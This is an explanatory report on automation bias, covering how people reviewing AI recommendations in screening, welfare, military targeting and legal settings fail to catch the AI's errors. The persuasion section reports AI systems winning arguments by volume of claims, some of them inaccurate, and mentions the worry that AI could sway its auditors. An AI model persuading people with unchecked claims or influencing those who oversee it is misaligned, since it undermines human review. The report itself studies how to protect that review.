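# Safeguards that protect human judgement from the pull of AI recommendations

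## What is the difference between checking procedure and protecting judgement?

A decision-support system is software that ranks, classifies or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. Hospitals, welfare offices and armed forces use such systems, and many rules require a person to review the output before it takes effect. The operator is the person who must accept, change or reject the recommendation, though "reviewer" is the more natural word when the work is going through case files. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation.

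The requirement assumes that a person reviewing a wrong recommendation will notice the error, but people often don't. A qualified operator can open the file, spend a plausible amount of time on it, and sign, yet do nothing more than adopt the machine's answer. Safeguards can therefore have two different aims. Procedural oversight consists of rules and checks which establish that a qualified person with authority reviewed the output and left a record of doing so. Cognitive protection consists of measures meant to keep the operator's reasoning based on the evidence when the recommendation is wrong.

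### Three places where people review recommendations

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and if either sees something suspicious, a conference of readers decides whether to call her back. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women through the programme at 12 sites where radiologists could choose whether to use a commercial AI system for each examination. The software puts a "normal" tag on the examinations it scores as least suspicious. When it scores an examination as highly suspicious, it shows nothing until the radiologist has read the images. If she finds them unremarkable, an alert appears with the suspect region marked, and she must accept or reject it.

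Radiologists saw that alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer. Another 8,032 examinations went to the conference despite a "normal" tag, and 20 of those women had cancer. AI-supported readings found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without AI, but the radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustment. The alert appears only after the radiologist has made a first judgement, meaning her own answer, recorded before she sees the recommendation, while the "normal" tag is in her worklist from the start.

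The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes an older case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories from data such as age, education and work history, and the category determined their level of support. Client advisers had formal authority to override the classification, but they had excessive workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

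*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, sketches how a military system that recommends targets might work. The software combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social-media posts into a ranked target list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks a target and requests strike options, which the software also generates. A human authorises the strike, but by then the software has shaped most of the options.

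The American military now uses the Maven Smart System. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says the system's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included large language models, the technology behind chatbots. She describes an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the system had flagged each target. This is one soldier's story, and the military maintains that commanders always make the final call. The trouble is that both can be true. Critics raised a similar worry about speed at a Washington hearing in September 2026, which Oliverio (2026) covered in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

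### Relying too much, relying too little

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. It leads to errors of commission, in which the operator acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the operator misses something because the machine did not flag it.

The clearest figures on errors of commission come from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when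 it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures cannot be applied directly to practice because the system was simulated. Part of the gap may also exist because correct suggestions helped the readers.

In a small pilot study in July 2026, ten readers assessed 60 mammography cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. But on the cancer-free cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly gave the all-clear more often with the AI than without it (39% against 21%). With only ten readers, the exact figures are uncertain, but they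 suggest that a person who is good at dismissing false alarms may still be bad at noticing what the AI has failed to flag. *MDEF-AI*, a proposal for evaluating clinical systems, suggests the name "AI Omission Trust" for treating a missing alert as positive evidence that the patient is fine.

The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues include a case involving the US Navy's AEGIS combat system, in which bias against the automation caused harm. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that research on automation has long treated this as a trade-off between automation bias and operators "doing everything themselves".

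The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring only one half of this can mislead badly. In a radiography experiment reported in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted images before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 where it was incorrect (by 9.6 among students). A hospital that looked only at the average would see an improvement and might never learn that accuracy fell where the AI was wrong.

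### Two reviewers, forty seconds

Suppose a welfare office pays a housing allowance to tenants whose income falls below a threshold. Software reads each application and displays "approve" or "refuse", and a reviewer decides. Two reviewers with the same training certificate, Marta and Jonas, each open the same file, for which the software displays "approve". Each spends 40 seconds on it and clicks "approve".

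Marta compared the payslips with the threshold and checked that the lease was in the applicant's name. Jonas read the word "approve", scrolled to the bottom and agreed. The log now holds two identical rows: qualified reviewer, file opened, 40 seconds, approved. Both decisions are correct. An inspector who has only the log cannot tell that Jonas made no judgement about the applicant. The recorded time would not help much either. In the German screening study, the mean reading time for examinations tagged "normal" was 39 seconds, and a trained reader can assess an examination properly in that time.

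If the software misreads a payslip and displays "refuse", but the payslips, the lease and the threshold stay the same, Marta still approves because nothing she based her decision on has changed. Jonas refuses, so a tenant who qualifies doesn't get the money.

This gives a definition. Judgement is protected to the extent that the decision follows the evidence when the recommendation is wrong.

The definition includes "to the extent" because protection comes in degrees. The veteran radiologists, who got 46% of ratings right when the AI's suggestion was wrong, were better protected than the novices, who got 20% right, but neither group was protected enough. The definition covers only wrong recommendations because when a recommendation is right, following the evidence and following the AI lead to the same decision.

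It also leaves operators free to change their minds. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* collected radiology residents' reasons for revising their readings after they saw an AI's output. When residents changed the rating itself, the reasons were split fairly evenly: the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, or the reason was unclear. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A resident who looks again at the marked spot and sees a lesion is following the evidence, which the AI is meant to help her find.

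People can read the evidence correctly and still follow a wrong AI recommendation. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents in a simulation received wrong AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they still classified correctly, they changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. This is why the definition depends on the operator's decision and not on what the operator noticed.

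Nobody can observe the decision Jonas would have made if the screen had shown something else. An organisation can approximate it with a seeded error, a deliberately wrong recommendation placed in the workflow to test whether reviewers catch it, but measuring reliance well takes more than that.

### Independence is not disagreement

It would be a mistake for a manager to look for high override rates, because a reviewer can override many recommendations without catching many errors. Suppose the software processes 1,000 applications and gets 950 right. Jonas accepts every recommendation. Marta overrides 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations and accepts the rest. A colleague, Piotr, has heard that management wants to see independent thinking, so he overrides 40 recommendations at random. On average, two of the recommendations he overrides will be wrong.

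| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Marta | 40 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Piotr | 40 | 2 | 38 | 86 |

Marta and Piotr each agree with the software 96% of the time, but the office would do better with no reviewer than with Piotr. If the software were perfect for a month, Marta would never override it, and her judgement would be as independent as before.

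Independence concerns where the answer comes from. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models in software development, describes it as a property of the human and the machine as a pair that erodes with exposure. Developers who read an assistant's output adopt its assumptions and then tend to make mistakes in the same places as the assistant. A second check is useful only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first.

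That depends on the inputs as well as the person. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that human oversight in war is plausible if people keep independent inputs, but may be illusory if they rely on the same inputs as the machine. Similarly, Marta caught the error because she could open the payslip. If her screen had shown only the income figure that the software extracted, she would have reached the wrong answer however carefully she reasoned.

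### Why the procedure still matters

The certificate and the log are still needed. Marta's reasoning cannot help the applicant if she lacks the authority to act on it, as happened to the Polish advisers whose managers prohibited overrides. Marta also still gets ten files wrong. Those ten applicants need a way to appeal that does not go through her, and an appeal needs a record of who decided what and why. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects that research on automation bias usually focuses on the professional at the screen and leaves out the person whose life the decision affects. The objection seems right, and better interfaces for the professional do not address it.

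*Don't blame me* (2026) gives another reason to protect judgement, treating genuine moral responsibility as one purpose of having a human overseer, separate from whether decisions improve. In its experiment, participants faced a dangerous situation with six possible actions, and a simulated, perfectly accurate AI left all six, four, two or only one of them selectable. Greying out the unsafe options may well prevent harm, but a person left with one option decides only in a formal sense.

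Procedure alone can also do damage by shifting blame onto the reviewer. If the tenant complains about the wrongful refusal, the log shows that Jonas, a certified reviewer, refused the application. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites the term "moral crumple zone", coined by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish for the human component that absorbs the blame when the whole system malfunctions.

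### A distinction without a settled name

Several recent authors make roughly this distinction, but they draw the line in different places. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) warns American policymakers not to confuse human presence with human judgement. He wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect an AI system's failures after repeated exposure to it, which is close to asking what Jonas does when the screen is wrong.

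The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when active human involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions rather than being a procedural formality. Jonas's oversight doesn't qualify, because he improves nothing. Taken literally, the definition also excludes Marta's oversight in any month when the software makes no mistakes, because she improves nothing that month. Asking what the operator would do with a wrong recommendation avoids that problem, but the answer is harder to check.

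Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, start from the observation that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. They call the remedy "cognitive scaffolding", which includes both features that developers build, such as deliberate points of friction, and measures that employers arrange, such as staff rotation and practice that preserves skills. The Stanford piece uses the term "cognitive autonomy". "Cognitive forcing" is an established but narrower term for a step in the task that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. Two academics at Wharton proposed the term "cognitive surrender" in February 2026 for the failure itself, in which a person adopts the AI's judgement as their own. "Cognitive protection" is a convenient label for all the protective measures, but anyone looking for the research will have to search under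 most of the other names.

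## Why do people follow a machine's wrong advice?

When the software displayed "refuse" for a tenant who qualified, Jonas refused. Perhaps he knew that the software makes mistakes, but skipped checking the payslips to save time and effort because the screen already showed an answer. Or perhaps he did check them and saw an income below the threshold, but trusted the software too much and decided that it must be using information he didn't have.

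If Jonas is saving effort, he needs different help than if he trusts the software too much. Putting the payslip right beside the recommendation might be enough for the Jonas who is saving effort, but telling him that 5% of recommendations are wrong would do little, because he already knows that. The Jonas who trusts too much has already seen the payslip, so he needs to learn where the software fails and that his own reading is sometimes better. Few experiments separate effort from trust cleanly, but several offer clues.

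### The recommendation replaces the search for evidence

The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues described automation bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software). A heuristic is a mental shortcut. On this account, the operator never weighs the advice against the evidence, because she stops looking for evidence once she has an answer.

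*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the founding experiment, which compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The volunteers were 80 students in two groups, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives the fullest account of what appears to be the same experiment.

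Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, the student had to press the correct button. There were 100 such events over eight short flights. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

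Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. (Skitka's discussion puts accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but her averages imply 59%, and only that figure fits her totals.)

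The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because they did much better on the 88 events where it worked. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) describes a similar pattern in research on clinical decision support, in which performance usually improves but people often fail to recognise the new errors that come with the support.

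The students underestimated the aid. It was 94% reliable both at announcing events and at giving correct instructions, but they guessed about 81% and 82%. They still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, even with perfect instruments in front of them. Too much trust alone can hardly explain that. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, which fits the effort explanation better.

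But students' errors were related to how much they trusted the aid. In Skitka's table of correlations, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but she reports the opposite in her written summary. The correlations come from only 39 people, so neither version is strong evidence.

In an experiment on electronic prescribing, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi used viewing time as a sign of how much participants verified a prescription. Viewing time fell when participants had decision support. When the support was wrong, less checking was associated with more prescribing errors.

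Forgetting to check does not seem to be the main problem. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions for half the participants. Neither this prompt nor having a second crew member to help watch the instruments made a difference to participants' errors.

### Checking too little, or dismissing what they see?

An operator may also look at contradictory evidence but give it too little weight. Skitka tried to separate this error from a failure to look, using written scenarios in three studies with 200 students in total. In one scenario, a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The flight computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges indicate that engine 2 is failing. The students learned how reliable the computer and the gauges were (say, 50% and 80%) and chose which engine to shut down. They made 18 such choices with different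 reliabilities and risks.

Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students had no general preference for the computer. Most chose whichever source was more reliable. In scenarios about a car and a nuclear plant, the averages were −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they fail to look at other evidence, since participants weighed that evidence fairly when they saw it.

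In the car and nuclear scenarios, students also showed a bias towards action, tending to favour it when one source recommended doing something and the other recommended doing nothing. In the nuclear scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated the need for one. Decision-support systems often recommend action, so part of what looks like deference to a machine may be a preference for doing something.

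This evidence is not enough to rule out discounting, though. The scenarios gave the students both readings and their reliabilities in writing, and the students had nothing else to do, so the results show that people can weigh conflicting sources sensibly under easy conditions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays and found that they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present, which is a worse error than skipping a check.

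Clinicians often already have the evidence on the screen when a machine advises them. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that the computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases. The radiologists in the mammography experiment also had the image in front of them when they followed wrong suggestions. It is difficult to say whether they dismissed what they saw or never searched the image properly, because a person can look at an image without searching it.

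### The recommendation becomes the starting point

If the recommendation is a number, it can also act as an anchor. People start from the number they have seen and adjust away from it, but they tend to stop too soon. Researchers measure how far advice moves an estimate with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose Marta estimates a 40% chance that a tenant will fall behind on the rent. The software displays 70%, and she changes her estimate to 61%. She has moved 21 of a possible 30 points, so the weight she gave the advice is 21/30, or 0.7. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 means she moved halfway towards it, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight is undefined if the advice equals her first estimate. It is also of little use for a choice between "approve" and "refuse", where one can only count how often people switch.

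We can't tell from the weight alone whether Marta should have changed her estimate. With the same weight, the advice cut her error from 30 points to 9 if the true chance is 70%, but raised it from 5 points to 16 if the true chance is 45%.

A high weight can even be the best policy on average. If Marta and the software both make unbiased and independent errors, the most accurate blend gives the advice a weight of

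Marta's error variance / (Marta's error variance + the software's error variance)

If her typical error is 15 points and the software's is 10, the weight on the software's estimate comes to 225/325, or about 0.7. But a fixed weight of 0.7 doesn't protect her when the software is badly wrong. Appropriate reliance requires her to lower the weight in those cases, which she can do only if she can recognize them from the evidence.

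The formula also works only if people make a judgement before they see the advice. The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw the suggested rating along with the image, so nobody can calculate how far it moved them, though anchoring may explain some of their errors. Even with a first judgement, the formula doesn't show why someone changed their mind. Marta could reach 61% because further adjustment is hard work, because she thinks the software knows better, or because it made her look at the file again and notice a missed payment.

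### Why better software can make its errors harder to catch

High accuracy may contribute to automation bias. In a systematic review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) explain that accuracy creates trust, and that people who trust automation more are less likely to detect its failures. This trust is reasonable because the software is right nearly all the time, but it carries over to the rare cases where the software is wrong.

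Checking is also less rewarding when the software is more accurate, because it turns up fewer errors. If Marta spends 40 seconds on each file and the software gets one in 20 wrong, she finds an error about every 13 minutes, but if it gets one in 1,000 wrong, she finds one about every 11 hours. Even a reviewer who knows the exact error rate might then start to skim, and she would get little practice at recognising errors.

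Better software can make the overall result better or worse, depending on whether the number of errors falls by a larger factor than Marta's share of missed errors rises. Previously, the software got 50 of 1,000 applications wrong and she corrected 40, which left 10 wrong decisions. Suppose a new version gets only 20 wrong, but she has relaxed and catches only 8 of them. That leaves 12 wrong decisions, two more than before. If she caught half of the errors, the total would stay at 10, and if she caught more than half, it would fall.

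According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and they are at the end of a shift. Reliability affects both how much people trust the system and how much effort they put into checking it, while a long shift and a heavy workload mostly make checking harder. The article also notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. This is worrying for screening, where most cases are tagged normal.

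The evidence on how much workload matters is mixed. Researchers had long associated automation bias with multitasking, but in their review Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, typically diagnosis, where the advice was difficult to verify. They connect the bias with cognitive load, the mental work that a task demands, and suggest reducing that load. Yet *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that neither task complexity nor interruptions affected errors from automation bias. The review's evidence is also uneven, as few of its studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

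### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint from the Wharton School, reports a newer set of experiments. It distinguishes cognitive surrender from "cognitive offloading", in which people hand part of a task to a tool but keep reasoning, as they do with a calculator.

Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an attractive wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI access could open a chat with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the attractive wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale.

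The table gives the results for each condition. The last two columns count only questions for which the participant opened the chat.

| Condition | Correct without AI | Followed a correct AI answer | Followed a wrong AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, 359 people in a laboratory | 45.8% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit, 257 people | 46.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per question, 228 people | 32.6% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
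| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback, 212 people | 42.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback, 238 people | 64.2% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

People followed the AI's wrong answer on roughly four in ten of the questions for which it had one ready. Press accounts put the share at about three quarters. The paper's figure is 73.2%, but it covers only the questions for which people had opened the chat, and they opened it for about half.

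Even 73.2% overstates the AI's influence, because some participants who "followed" its wrong answer would have given that answer anyway. People often reach it by themselves, and participants without AI in the first experiment got 54% of the questions wrong. Accuracy, a cleaner measure, rose from 45.8% without AI to 71.0% when the AI was right and fell to 31.5% when it was wrong. The 14-point loss is substantial given that these figures include the questions for which people never opened the chat.

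People with AI access also reported higher confidence (77% on average, compared with 65% for those without), although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately, and their confidence was about the same whether the AI had been right or wrong. Higher confidence still went with somewhat better odds of a correct answer, but an operator's confidence after reading a recommendation is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

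The 30-second limit made people worse at correcting the AI's wrong answers, but not noticeably more willing to follow them. Across all the experiments, people who had opened the chat and received a wrong answer rejected it and solved the problem 19.7% of the time. Under the time limit, they did so only 6.2% of the time, and another 13.8% of the time they rejected the AI's answer but still got the question wrong. Shaw and Nave counted a question as wrong if time ran out, which probably accounts for some of the drop.

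Payment and feedback helped more. Participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right. They followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers and slightly more of its correct ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious of the AI. But when the AI was wrong, they still got only 45.5% of the questions right, compared with 64.2% for people working without it under the same conditions.

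Payment gives people a reason to make an effort, and feedback can correct their trust by showing them that the AI has misled them. The experiment always combined the two, so we cannot tell which one worked. Such feedback would also be hard to reproduce in a welfare office, where Jonas may learn of a wrongful refusal months later or never.

Differences between people suggest that both effort and trust matter. Participants who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a reasoning test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were less likely to follow them. However, participants answered the questions about trust after the puzzles, so their experience with the chat may have influenced how much trust they reported.

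The participants were solving low-stakes puzzles and had no professional duty to check anything. Their AI was also wrong about half the time, far more often than an employer would accept. But they had to choose to open the chat, whereas Jonas sees the recommendation whether he wants it or not. The percentages could therefore be too high or too low for case review and should not be applied to it.

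### When the machine argues its case

Older decision-support systems mostly displayed a label, a score or an alarm. A language model can also give reasons, and people may accept a wrong answer because the reasons sound good. The chat in Shaw and Nave's experiments gave reasons with every answer, so the experiments cannot show how much those reasons contributed to people accepting wrong answers.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first released in June 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose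 the issues, were paid to research them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The AI systems moved people's attitudes 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place, the AI still led by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, for each £1 that participants could give away, AI raised 14.7 pence more for Save the Children than professional canvassers did.

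The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at spotting inaccuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether they felt their partner had made things up.

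The AI's effect on attitudes dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 by a follow-up five to ten months later. But an operator who signs a decision within a minute of reading the recommendation acts before the effect has had time to fade.

The experts in this study were the people doing the persuading, and the people they persuaded were online volunteers, so the study does not show that an AI can talk a trained reviewer out of a correct decision. The volunteers discussed small donations and political questions on which reasonable people differ, and nobody asked them to check anything against a case file. They also didn't know whether their partner was a human or an AI, while a reviewer normally knows that a recommendation comes from software. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, which a benefits system or a mammography tool should not do.

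The finding about volume may still matter for review work. A reviewer with 40 seconds can compare one payslip with one threshold, but she can't check 37 claims. If she judges a case by how many reasons the software lists, a longer explanation could make a wrong recommendation harder to reject. Testing this hypothesis would require giving trained reviewers a real file, a wrong recommendation and explanations of different lengths. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the worry that AI systems could sway the people who audit them, but none of their four experiments tested it.

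## What do laws and policies require of human review?

Under a law on human review, the welfare office can meet a procedural duty by having Jonas at the desk, because he has the certificate, the authority and the log entry. But it breaches a cognitive duty if its reviewers follow the software instead of the evidence whenever the software is wrong.

Laws and policies contain more duties about how reviewers should think than one might expect, but they mostly lack a way to check whether anyone has met them.

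### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, education, credit assessment and access to essential services. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the provision on human oversight as it stood on 27 July 2026. This provision mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

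| Duty | Who must act | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system and its interface so that people can oversee it effectively | Provider | Cognitive |
| Enable overseers to understand the system's limits and notice malfunctions | Provider | Cognitive |
| Enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias | Provider | Cognitive |
| Enable overseers to interpret the output correctly | Provider | Cognitive |
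| Enable overseers to disregard, override or reverse the output | Provider | Procedural |
| Enable overseers to stop the system | Provider | Procedural |
| Ensure that two people confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Both | Procedural |
| Assign overseers who have competence, training, authority and support | Deployer | Mostly procedural |

Half of these duties concern the overseer's thinking, but the provider mostly just has to make that thinking possible. Jonas's software could come with a manual on its weak points and a warning about automation bias on every screen. These would enable him to understand the system and stay aware of the bias, but he could still refuse the tenant. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a court might decide that the manual and the warning fall short, though the article contains no test of effectiveness.

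The two-person rule is the most specific of these duties. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The duty is still procedural, because both people start from the software's match. Two reviewers like Jonas would both confirm it. How much a second reviewer adds depends on how the organisation arranges the review.

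The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum when EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. A false match in these settings could lead to someone's arrest or removal from the country.

Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated (activeMind.legal, *Article 26*). The office therefore seems largely free to decide how many files Jonas must review in an hour, although one could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time. According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies point to an organisational chart and assume that it proves they have met the duty. A chart that names Jonas as the reviewer doesn't show what he does with a file.

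Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Both were due to apply to most of them from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act shortly before then. The National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July and moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A benefits system would normally belong to the first group and a mammography tool to the second. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

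### Data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or made with the person's consent.

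Read literally, the word "solely" means that the rule doesn't cover a decision if a human is involved in any way. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that this gives organisations a reason to add a person who only approves the machine's output. The office could employ Jonas for that purpose.

In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice took a less literal view of Article 22. SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores lenders use to decide on loans. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the ruling means that Article 22 can apply when the automated result was decisive for the final decision, even if a person at the bank had the formal and practical power to decide otherwise.

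This brings Article 22 closer to a cognitive duty. If Jonas adopts whatever the screen displays, the office can no longer rely on his presence alone to show that a human made the decision. But it is hard for an outsider to prove what was decisive, and the agreement rate alone is not enough, because Marta nearly always agrees with the software too. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight articles and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

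The United Kingdom put a similar idea into law with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The phrase had already appeared in guidance. In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, warned that the rule on solely automated decisions still applies when a human has merely "rubber-stamped" the decision. According to Green, under both the regulator's guidance and its 2018 EU counterpart, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to disagree, and should weigh the recommendation alongside all the other available information. Marta's work broadly fits this description.

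Both documents also treat very frequent agreement with the AI as a sign that the decisions are really automated. A manager who acts on this warning may end up with more reviewers like Piotr, who overrides its recommendations at random.

### Military rules

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the main military policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive does not define "appropriate", so the level can vary with the weapon and the situation.

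The directive governs how weapons are designed and fielded, although the phrase sounds as if it is about how people think. The artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" was using software that recommended targets to him. Requiring that a weapon allow human judgement does not establish how closely he has to examine each recommendation.

Two international texts quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) address automation bias directly. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. It urges states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its limits, make judgements that fit the context, and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The May 2025 provisional text from the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons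 calls for measures "to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

The Declaration and the UN text both go further than the AI Act's duty to enable awareness of automation bias. Under the Declaration, training is partly meant to reduce the risk of that bias. The UN wording is broader because it also covers detecting the bias, which requires a military to examine how its personnel respond to wrong recommendations. But the Declaration is not legally binding, the UN text was only a draft, and a state can cite the words "as much as possible" to justify doing little.

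### Green's objections to human oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them into three groups. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasised human discretion, and ten of those concerned risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. The remaining seven called for "meaningful" human input.

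His first objection is that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. Police in London who used live facial recognition followed it too readily, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk-assessment tools but tended to use that discretion badly, frequently detaining defendants whom the tools had recommended for release.

Green argues that stronger wording does not solve this problem. Under policies that call for meaningful input, reviewers are usually supposed to have authority, understand the algorithm and avoid depending on it. American judges already have that authority. Explanations meant to improve understanding can increase trust in wrong advice, and training has not eliminated automation bias.

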